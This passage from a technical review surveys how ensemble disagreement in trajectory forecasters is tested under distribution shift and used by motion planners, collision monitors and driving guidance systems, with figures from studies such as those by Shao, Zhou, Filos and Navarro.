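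Shao and colleagues trained a separate ensemble at each of six intersections, one in China, one in Bulgaria and four in the United States, and tested each on all six. All six ensembles forecast the same test cases at each intersection, but only one had trained there, so the comparison separates unfamiliar traffic from difficult traffic. On the Chinese test cases, a single model trained there had an ADE of 0.41 metres. Models trained at the other five intersections had an ADE 95 to 265 percent higher, at roughly 0.8 to 1.5 metres. Since these models forecast the same cases, the additional error came from what they had not learned.

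Ensembles were more accurate than single models nearly everywhere, but averaging could not make up for missing data. In the worst case, an ensemble trained on data from elsewhere had more than three times the error of the one trained on Chinese data. The models trained on Bulgarian data did worst overall. The researchers attribute this to a smaller dataset and to noise, since roadside cameras recorded the Bulgarian traffic while drones recorded the rest. Some of the apparent differences between countries may therefore come from how the traffic was recorded.

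The spread generally rose with the error when the intersection changed. Part of this rise may come from speed rather than unfamiliarity, because traffic was faster at three of the foreign intersections and the spread of positions grows with speed. Comparing the six ensembles on the same test cases, instead of one ensemble across intersections, removes this effect.

### Damaged inputs

Distelzweig and colleagues kept their forecasters and the nuScenes recordings, and altered the inputs in four ways, some of which they also combined.

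| Alteration | What changes |
|---|---|
| Reversed history | The past of the car in question runs backwards |
| Scrambled history | The past positions of the car are in random order |
| Blackout | Half of the past is set to zero for all vehicles |
| Lane deletion | Three quarters of the lanes, chosen at random, disappear from the map |

Errors rose in all these tests, but they usually rose less for three-member ensembles than for single models. The ensemble with one member of each design (LaPred, LAformer and PGP) was the most robust, and its error rose less than that of the single models in every comparison.

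The researchers compared the distribution of this mixed ensemble's uncertainty on the original and altered data to see whether it could reveal the alterations. Model uncertainty separated the two most clearly. For every alteration except the blackout, its median was above the upper quartile of the original data. An alarm set at that quartile would catch more than half of the cases with those alterations, but it would also go off in a quarter of the normal ones. Motion uncertainty also rose, but it separated the original and altered data less clearly.

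For the blackout, the median exceeded only the median of the original data. This is unfortunate, because a gap in the tracking is probably the most realistic of the four faults. A scrambled history is easy to detect without an ensemble by checking whether successive positions are physically possible.

The correlation between total uncertainty and the minADE fell on most of the altered data, so the errors were ranked less well, though it rose in some cases. Ensembles still ranked the errors better than single models in more than half of the comparisons for every configuration, and the mixed ensemble did so in all of them. Ensembles made with dropout did better on this count than separately trained copies for two of the three designs, so the order of the two methods on normal data did not hold here.

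The researchers also compared their measure of model uncertainty with the variance of log-likelihoods from Robust Imitative Planning. Their measure correlated better with the error in 41 of 42 combinations of ensemble and alteration.

The experiment includes only one mixed ensemble of three, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from variety and how much from these particular models.

### Making shifts from existing recordings

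Each of these studies chose its own kind of shift, so their results are hard to compare. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, published in August 2026, propose a common recipe that needs no new recordings. A first function $c$ describes each scene $s$ by some property, and a second function $f$ assigns it to one of two groups according to that property:

$$f(c(s)) \in \{\text{seen},\ \text{unseen}\} .$$

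Models train only on the seen group. Because all scenes come from one dataset, the sensors and format stay the same, which avoids the problem with the Bulgarian cameras. The researchers applied the recipe in three ways to about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset.

- For the first benchmark, they counted the road users that do not influence the self-driving car, according to human annotators. They held out the 15 percent of scenes with the most, and deleted these irrelevant road users from them.
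- For the second, they scored how risky each scene is for the self-driving car and held out the riskiest 15 percent.
- For the third, they turned each road map into a network of points and lines, sorted the maps into ten groups by structure, and held out the groups that stood out most clearly from the rest.

The five trained models are four published forecasters and a naive one, which receives only the past path of the vehicle it forecasts. The table shows how much worse, on average, they did on unseen scenes than on seen ones. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a forecast path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's true path.

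| Unseen scenes | minADE | minFDE | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.4% | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Many irrelevant road users, deleted | +23.8% | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Risky scenes | +13.6% | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Unusual road layouts | +12.7% | +13.0% | −5.4% |

A model's minADE, which measures error in metres, can improve while its collision rate gets worse, so a test that reports only minADE can miss the most dangerous kind of failure. The unusual layouts are mostly long, straight, fast roads with few crossings. They look easier than the city streets in the training data, but the errors on them were larger. For the risky scenes, the benchmark cannot show whether errors come from unfamiliarity or difficulty, because no model was trained on similar scenes and then tested on the same cases. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per benchmark, so differences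 of a few percent may come from the random seed.

Two scores summarise the results. Both divide the error of a reference by the error of the model, so higher is better. The quality score uses the naive forecaster as the reference. The stability score uses the same model trained on a random split, so it measures how much of its usual performance the model keeps. Averaged over the three benchmarks, Wayformer had the best quality score, 2.80, and a stability score of 0.95. The naive forecaster had a quality score of 1 by definition and the best stability score, 1.03, since a model that ignores the map and the other traffic is little affected when they change. Stability can be misleading for the spread too, because an ensemble whose spread is equally uninformative everywhere would look perfectly stable.

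The benchmark measures forecasting errors but not uncertainty. An engineer could add an uncertainty test by training an ensemble on the seen scenes, comparing its spread on seen and unseen scenes, and then checking how well the spread ranks errors within the unseen group. Navarro and colleagues list transfer between cities among the shifts still to be added, and note that driving trajectory datasets generally lack weather and time of day. The Shifts scenes are an exception, with labels for both.

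## Using the spread in motion planning

The tests so far compare an ensemble's spread with the forecasting error. Whether the spread makes driving safer depends on how the planner responds to it. A common kind of planner generates several candidate plans for the car, scores each for discomfort, delay and danger, and starts on the one with the best score. It repeats this a fraction of a second later. An ensemble gives the planner several forecasts of where other road users will be, so each plan can have several scores.

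Suppose an autonomous car is planning to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. Four of the five ensemble members forecast that the oncoming car will turn off first, and the fifth forecasts that it will go straight. The costs below are invented, with a collision set at 100.

| Plan | Cost under members 1 to 4 | Cost under member 5 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn now | 1 | 100 | 20.8 | 100 |
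| Edge forward | 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 12 |
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A planner that uses only member 1 turns now. One that averages the costs edges forward, and one that judges each plan by its worst cost waits. Averaging in effect gives the fifth member's forecast a probability of one in five, although the real probability may be very different. Judging by the worst cost ignores how many members disagree, so a single faulty member can keep the car waiting. Filos and colleagues mention a compromise, averaging only the worst few costs. With the worst two, the plans' average costs are 50.5, 8 and 10, so the car edges forward.

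A planner can also merge the members into one forecast and use the spread separately. It can keep more distance from road users whose forecasts have a large covariance, or brake or hand control to a human when the spread passes a threshold.

### Planning against the worst member

Zhou and colleagues adapted an existing planner to the worst-member rule. It works as follows.

1. Choose ten end points that differ in how far ahead they lie and how far to the side of the route.
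2. Connect the car's current state to each end point with a smooth curve. These ten curves are the candidate plans.
3. Give each plan a cost for jerky motion, travel time and sideways offset.
4. For every member, check in steps of 0.1 seconds whether the plan collides with that member's forecasts. If it does, its cost under that member is infinite.
5. Keep each plan's highest cost over all members, and drive the plan for which this is lowest.

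For plan $\tau$ and member $m$, with weights from the paper, this is

$$C_m(\tau) = 0.1\,J + 0.1\,g(T) + 1.0\,h(b) + \phi_m(\tau), \qquad \tau^{*} = \arg\min_{\tau}\,\max_m\, C_m(\tau),$$

where $J$ is the squared jerk added up over the plan, $T$ its duration, $b$ its sideways offset, and $g$ and $h$ are fixed functions. The collision term $\phi_m$ is either zero or infinite, and it is the only term that depends on the member. The planner therefore picks the cheapest plan that collides with no member's forecast. Averaging the costs would give the same choice, because an average that includes an infinite cost is infinite. The two rules differ only if a collision has a finite cost, as in the invented example.

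Under the worst-member rule, adding a member to the ensemble can rule out a plan but can't make a rejected plan acceptable. If each member wrongly blocks the best plan in 2 percent of scenes, independently of the others, the planner loses its best plan in about 10 percent of scenes with five members and 18 percent with ten. A larger ensemble should therefore make the car slower, even if the extra members are no worse than the first.

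Zhou and colleagues tested the planner on an unprotected left turn in CARLA, a driving simulator. The other vehicles started at random positions with random intentions and ignored the traffic lights. The success rate is the share of planning runs that did not lead to a collision. Speeds are averages over the planned paths, in metres per second. The most common cases are the 10% with the most training data.

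| Members | Success rate | Failure rate | Speed | Speed, commonest cases | Reduction in ADE, best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.09% | 1.91% | 6.89 | 6.38 | 0% |
| 2 | 99.23% | 0.77% | 6.66 | 6.35 | 0.29% |
| 5 | 99.61% | 0.39% | 5.91 | 6.33 | 15.01% |
| 10 | 99.65% | 0.35% | 5.63 | 6.27 | 23.58% |

An ensemble of ten models had 82 percent fewer failures than a single model, and its planned speed was 18 percent lower. Adding a second model removed 60 percent of the failures and reduced speed by 3 percent. Going from five models to ten removed only a tenth of the remaining failures and reduced speed by another 5 percent.

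In the most common cases, using ten ensemble members lowered the speed by less than 2 percent, so the planner became cautious mainly where data were scarcer. This is indirect evidence that the members' forecasts differ more there. In one rare case, a car turned right at the intersection and then unexpectedly turned left. According to Zhou and colleagues, a single model might forecast that the car would keep turning right, while the ensemble's forecasts covered most of its actual path.

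The last column of the table gives little information about the spread, because it scores only the best member, chosen after the true path is known. It measures whether the forecast set covers that path. A worst-member planner needs that coverage, but good coverage doesn't imply that the spread is larger where the error is larger, and Zhou and colleagues report no correlation between the two. The measure also matches the safety results poorly. Adding the second member improved it by only 0.29 percent but prevented more than half of the failures, while adding the last five improved it a lot but prevented hardly any.

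Some of the safety gain may also come from slower driving. Zhou and colleagues did not test this by comparing the ensemble with a single-member planner that drives at the same reduced speed. They also rebuilt the test cases from the training cases, so the forecasters had already seen even the rarest ones. The experiment supports the worst-member rule for situations with few training examples in one kind of traffic scene, but it did not test the rule in situations with none.

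### Members that score the car's own plan

In Robust Imitative Planning, each member is a model of expert driving that gives a likelihood to the car's own plan. Filos and colleagues compared three ways of combining the members' log-likelihoods $\ln q_m(y)$ for a plan $y$:

$$\text{worst: } \min_m \ln q_m(y), \qquad \text{average: } \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln q_m(y), \qquad \text{best: } \max_m \ln q_m(y).$$

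The planner adds a term for closeness to the destination and then adjusts the plan in small steps until the total stops improving. The researchers trained the members on the simulator's autopilot in one CARLA town, then tested them in places unlike that town, including hills, roundabouts and turns that are not right-angled. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

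| Rule | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 47.1% |
| Best member | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% | 50.9% |
| Average | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% | 64.5% |
| Worst member | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% | 62.7% |

The best-member rule uses the same members and computation as the other two, but did no better overall than a single model. The gain therefore comes from avoiding plans that some members score as unlike expert driving, not simply from having more models.

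The averaging and worst-member rules each came first in two of the four tests. The results do not show which is better, because each test had 40 to 110 drives and the standard errors were 5 to 23 percentage points. The worst-member rule had fewer infractions per kilometre than the single model in all four tests, while averaging had more than the single model in the unusual turns, though these figures are also noisy.

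Filos and colleagues do not report speeds, so the effect on travel time is unknown. In the busy town, the cars covered 167 metres on average with the worst-member rule and 175 with the single model, so they did not become safer by standing still. Even the best rule failed in more than half of the roundabouts, so an ensemble does not replace training on the kind of road missing from the data.

The researchers also tried choosing from a fixed library of 64 plans, which was twenty times faster than adjusting a plan step by step. This worked as well as step-by-step adjustment in familiar scenes but was of no use in unfamiliar ones. A planner can avoid a danger that its ensemble members detect only if at least one of its candidate plans avoids it, and Zhou and colleagues' planner has only ten candidates.

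### Separate forecasts or one merged forecast

Shao et al. (2024) tested which kinds of uncertainty help a planner most. They split motion uncertainty into small deviations around one path, which they model with a Gaussian at each time step, and the choice between manoeuvres, which they model with a weighted mixture of four Gaussians. They estimate model uncertainty with an ensemble of five members trained on bootstrap samples.

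Their planner chooses from 225 ordinary plans and 16 emergency ones, which brake or accelerate as hard as the car allows. The danger of a plan is

$$C_r = \sum_i \max_t\, P_i^t\, H_i^t ,$$

where $P_i^t$ is the probability that the car collides with road user $i$ at time $t$, and $H_i^t$ is the harm this would cause, which depends on the masses, the relative speed and the angle of impact. With an ensemble, the planner calculates this risk for each member and then takes either the average or the worst value. Unlike in Zhou and colleagues' planner, the risk is finite, so the planner can weigh it against progress.

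The test used CommonRoad, a collection of recorded and simulated traffic scenes. The test set contained 400 of the 2,000 scenarios, so one percentage point corresponds to four scenarios.

| What the planner uses | Success | Collisions | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path, no uncertainty | 78.6% | 20.6% | 5.55 |
| One model, one bell curve | 83.9% | 15.4% | 5.66 |
| One model, four manoeuvres | 86.7% | 12.5% | 5.80 |
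| Five members merged into one bell curve | 84.6% | 14.6% | 5.65 |
| Five members, average risk | 87.5% | 11.7% | 5.72 |
| Five members, worst risk | 88.5% | 10.7% | 5.75 |
| Five members with four manoeuvres each, average risk | 91.4% | 7.8% | 5.82 |
| Five members with four manoeuvres each, worst risk | 90.9% | 8.3% | 5.88 |

The merged bell curve has the total covariance, which is the members' average noise plus the disagreement between them. A merged curve with only the average noise reached 84.9 percent, so adding the disagreement made no difference. Keeping the members separate helped, probably because a merged curve puts the highest probability between the members' forecasts. The planner may then avoid a place where no member expects the car to be.

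The same problem affects the first collision check, in which the planner discards plans that run into a forecast path. With the worst-risk rule, the planner succeeded 85.4 percent of the time when it checked plans against the average of the members' paths, and 88.5 percent when it checked them against each member's path separately.

Planning with the average risk again worked about as well as planning with the worst-case risk. With all kinds of uncertainty included, it succeeded in two more of the 400 scenarios.

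The planner that modeled uncertainty most completely was more cautious, yet it drove 5 percent faster than the one that modeled none. This may be partly because it weighs risks instead of ruling out every plan that looks unsafe under some ensemble member's forecast. Driving faster can also be safer. In one scenario, the planner with all three kinds of uncertainty escaped a vehicle approaching from behind by moving away quickly.

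Adding members beyond four had no clear effect on the success rate. Ensembles of four to ten members succeeded in 86.7 to 88.5 percent of scenarios, with the highest rate at five members and the lowest at six. With 400 scenarios, the standard error at these rates is about 1.6 points, so the peak at five is probably due to chance.

The ensemble was more useful when the inputs were poor. Shao and colleagues hid some road users from the planner and added noise to the measured positions of the others. The success rate of the single model with four manoeuvres dropped from 86.7 to 81.2 percent, while that of five members with one bell curve each dropped from 88.5 to 86.5 percent. This fits the idea that model uncertainty matters most when the data differ from the training data. Combining the two approaches gave 85.9 percent in this test, no better than the ensemble alone.

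All these collision rates are far too high for real traffic, partly because the CommonRoad planning problems are difficult. The differences between methods may be smaller in ordinary driving, where even the simplest planner rarely collides.

### Wider margins around pedestrians

Nayak and Eskandarian use the covariance to decide how much room a robot that moves like a small car should give pedestrians. Three ensemble members forecast each pedestrian's position and its noise up to 4.8 seconds ahead, and the planner merges these forecasts into one mean position with a total covariance. It then calculates the robot's best movements for that period, carries out the first step and repeats the process. The researchers tried three ways of keeping the robot away from pedestrians.

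- The fixed-distance rule requires the robot's centre to stay farther from the pedestrian's mean position than the radius of the robot, the radius of the pedestrian and the long half-axis of the covariance ellipse together. The radii are 0.3 and 0.15 metres. If the half-axis is 0.5 metres, the distance has to be at least 0.95 metres.
- The probability rule limits the chance of a collision. For a limit of 5 percent, the margin is 1.64 standard deviations in the direction of the robot, so the robot may pass closer on the side where the forecast is more certain.
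- The barrier rule limits how quickly the gap may shrink. If $h$ is the distance left beyond the required minimum, the next value has to be at least $(1-\gamma)h$. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and a gap of 2 metres, the robot may use up at most 0.4 metres of it in the next step.

They ran each rule five times among 20 pedestrians from recorded datasets.

| Rule | Path length | Time | Closest approach | Success |
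|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | 38.1 m | 20.0 s | 0.81 m | 100% |
| Probability | 19.4 m | 21.6 s | 2.25 m | 60% |
| Barrier | 16.8 m | 10.8 s | 1.03 m | 100% |

All three rules use the same forecasts, but the robot took about twice as long with the other two as with the barrier rule. How much caution delays the robot therefore depends on how the planner uses the covariance as well as on its size. The fixed-distance rule sent the robot on long detours because it treats the whole region of uncertainty around a pedestrian as impassable. The robot also did badly when it planned too short a time ahead. With 1.6-second forecasts it did not reach its goal. With 3.2-second forecasts it took a path of 16.9 metres, and with 4.8-second forecasts it took a longer path of 22.7 metres but arrived sooner.

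When the planner used only the mean positions, the robot hit a pedestrian. When it also used the covariance, the robot stayed at least 0.92 metres away, but its path was 5 percent longer and took 16 percent more time. These figures have no error margins. The planner based the distance from pedestrians on the total uncertainty, so the experiment does not show how much the disagreement between ensemble members contributed. A single model that forecasts its own noise might have done as well.

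In a second test, the robot had to pass two people in a corridor three metres wide, whose paths the researchers had recorded with a camera. With the probability rule, the robot at first could not find a way through and moved backwards, and it later came within 0.18 metres of a pedestrian, closer than Nayak and Eskandarian's safety limit of 0.2 metres. The robot took 17.2 seconds with the fixed-distance rule and 6.0 seconds with the barrier rule.

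The planner used the ensemble's covariance without calibrating it on recorded errors. Even if the covariance were calibrated, a margin of one standard deviation would contain far fewer than 95 percent of the true positions, and a wider margin would leave even less room in the corridor.

### Braking or handing over at a threshold

A threshold on the spread can be added without changing the planner. A monitor calculates the spread several times a second and brakes, or asks a human to take over, when the spread exceeds the threshold. Filos and colleagues set the threshold on a separate set of drives so that the alarm misses only a chosen share of crashes. They also examined the uncertainty four seconds before the accident in 50 crashes with each method. The variance of the ensemble members' log-likelihoods was a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single model was not.

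The extended version of the system asks an expert for the right plan when the spread exceeds the threshold, and trains on the answers while driving. In the experiments, the simulator's autopilot acted as the expert, and the success rate in the hardest tests rose with the number of answers. The researchers warn that such a system can forget what it learned earlier, and that a human, unlike the autopilot, needs time to take over.

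False alarms are the main difficulty, because failures are rare. Suppose one moment in 10,000 comes shortly before a failure, and the alarm goes off in 90 percent of these moments and in 1 percent of all others. There are then 111 false alarms for every correct one. A car that braked at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it.

The published thresholds come mostly from end-to-end systems, in which one large network turns sensor data directly into steering commands or a plan. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) trained several copies of a network that keeps a simulated car in its lane. They set the threshold from the variance of the copies' outputs in normal driving, then tested it in conditions such as snow and darkness and with deliberately damaged networks. Even small ensembles predicted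 most of the more than 250 failures several seconds ahead, without any false alarms. But lane keeping is a simple task, and its dangers come from the road rather than other drivers. The study also didn't test what the car should do after an alarm.

Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) also tested braking in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their ensemble consists of 128 plans for the car that one network produces from different random noise, rather than the outputs of separately trained models. The variance of the plans therefore mixes motion uncertainty with whatever model uncertainty the network captures. When the variance of the planned speeds exceeds a threshold, the car brakes to a standstill.

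This rule lowered collisions with vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre in CARLA simulator towns that were not in the training data. The overall driving score rose from 76.4 to 78.1, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 4 to 5 points between runs. In denser traffic, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the score also fell slightly, from 62.6 to 61.9, because the car ran out of time more often.

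Wintel and colleagues then ran the comparison missing from the left-turn experiment by removing the threshold and simply lowering the car's speed by 0.5 or 1.0 kilometres per hour. The larger reduction raised the driving score about as much as the threshold did, though more drives ran out of time. Much of the benefit may therefore come from driving more slowly, and braking at the right moments appears to add only a modest advantage. The threshold rule did tend to react to traffic. Of the 100 moments with the highest variance, 83 involved other road users, but the researchers could see no cause for the high variance in the remaining 17.

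Disagreement between ensemble members can also be a poor measure of collision risk. If all members choose the same plan and it leads into another car, their disagreement is zero. They also disagree when some would pass a parked van quickly and others slowly, even if both plans are safe. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a small monitor to predict collisions directly from the planner's internal outputs and the positions of the forecast paths relative to the plan. On nuScenes recordings, it ranked plans by collision risk significantly better than all the other methods they tried, including deep ensembles.

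The researchers also let the monitor brake a simulated car in scenes designed to cause accidents. The collision rate of one planner, UniAD, fell from 63.9 to 23.7 percent. This shows what a good alarm could achieve, but the alarm did not come from an ensemble. When the threshold was low enough to catch half of the collisions, 95 percent of the alarms in these scenes were correct, compared with 46.5 to 63.1 percent, depending on the planner, in the nuScenes recordings of ordinary driving.

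None of the planning experiments described here took place in a car on a public road, and none of the studies quotes a company as saying that its cars use ensemble disagreement. Companies did take part in the research. A Toyota research company in Shanghai employed one of Zhou's co-authors, and Zenseact in Gothenburg employed one of Xiong's. Cost is one obstacle to adoption. *Mimir* (2025), which proposes another end-to-end planner, criticises ensemble-based planning because training several models makes it significantly more expensive to deploy.

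### Vehicles that no member can see

Disagreement can also determine when a system learning to drive by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, gets help from an expert. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, several heads on a shared network each forecast the distribution of future rewards. The system measures their disagreement as either the average distance between pairs of these distributions or the variance of the heads' estimates of how bad the worst outcomes would be. The second measure leaves out differences between good outcomes, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid accidents.

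Both measures depend on the heads' input. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, May 2026) describes a case in which disagreement was low because important information was missing. A student network learned to drive on a simulated motorway from incomplete observations, guided by a teacher network that had complete observations. Five small networks predicted what the student would observe next, and when their predictions differed, the student had to follow the teacher more closely.

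In the hardest setting, each neighbouring vehicle had a 50 percent chance of disappearing from the student's view at every step. The guidance fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps, although one would expect high uncertainty with about half of the traffic invisible. A hidden vehicle appeared as zeros both in the networks' input and in the observation they had to predict. Zeros are easy to predict, so the five networks agreed. Haklidir calls this observability blindness.

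A simple schedule that steadily reduced the guidance, without any ensemble, earned an average reward of 116.5 over three random seeds, compared with 89.2 for the ensemble. Haklidir proposes training the networks to predict the complete traffic scene, which is available from the simulator, so that they must infer hidden vehicles and their predictions can differ, but did not test this. The vehicles in the simulation also disappeared at random from one step to the next, while on a real road a lorry may hide a car for several seconds.

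The same problem affects ensembles that forecast other road users. If a child is hidden behind a parked van, the perception software does not list the child, so no member forecasts a path. The spread is zero, and a planner that guards against the worst member's forecast has no path to avoid. Widening the margins around the forecasts does not help either, because there is no forecast for the child.

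Shao and colleagues tested occlusion by hiding road users behind obstacles, without added noise. The success rate of the planner that does not use uncertainty stayed at 78.6 percent, and that of the most complete planner fell only from 91.4 to 91.1 percent. These results give little reassurance. The hidden road users probably mattered little in those scenes, since even a planner that took no precautions did as well as before. To deal with a hidden child, a planner needs a rule that depends on what the sensors can see, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the visible stretch of road.
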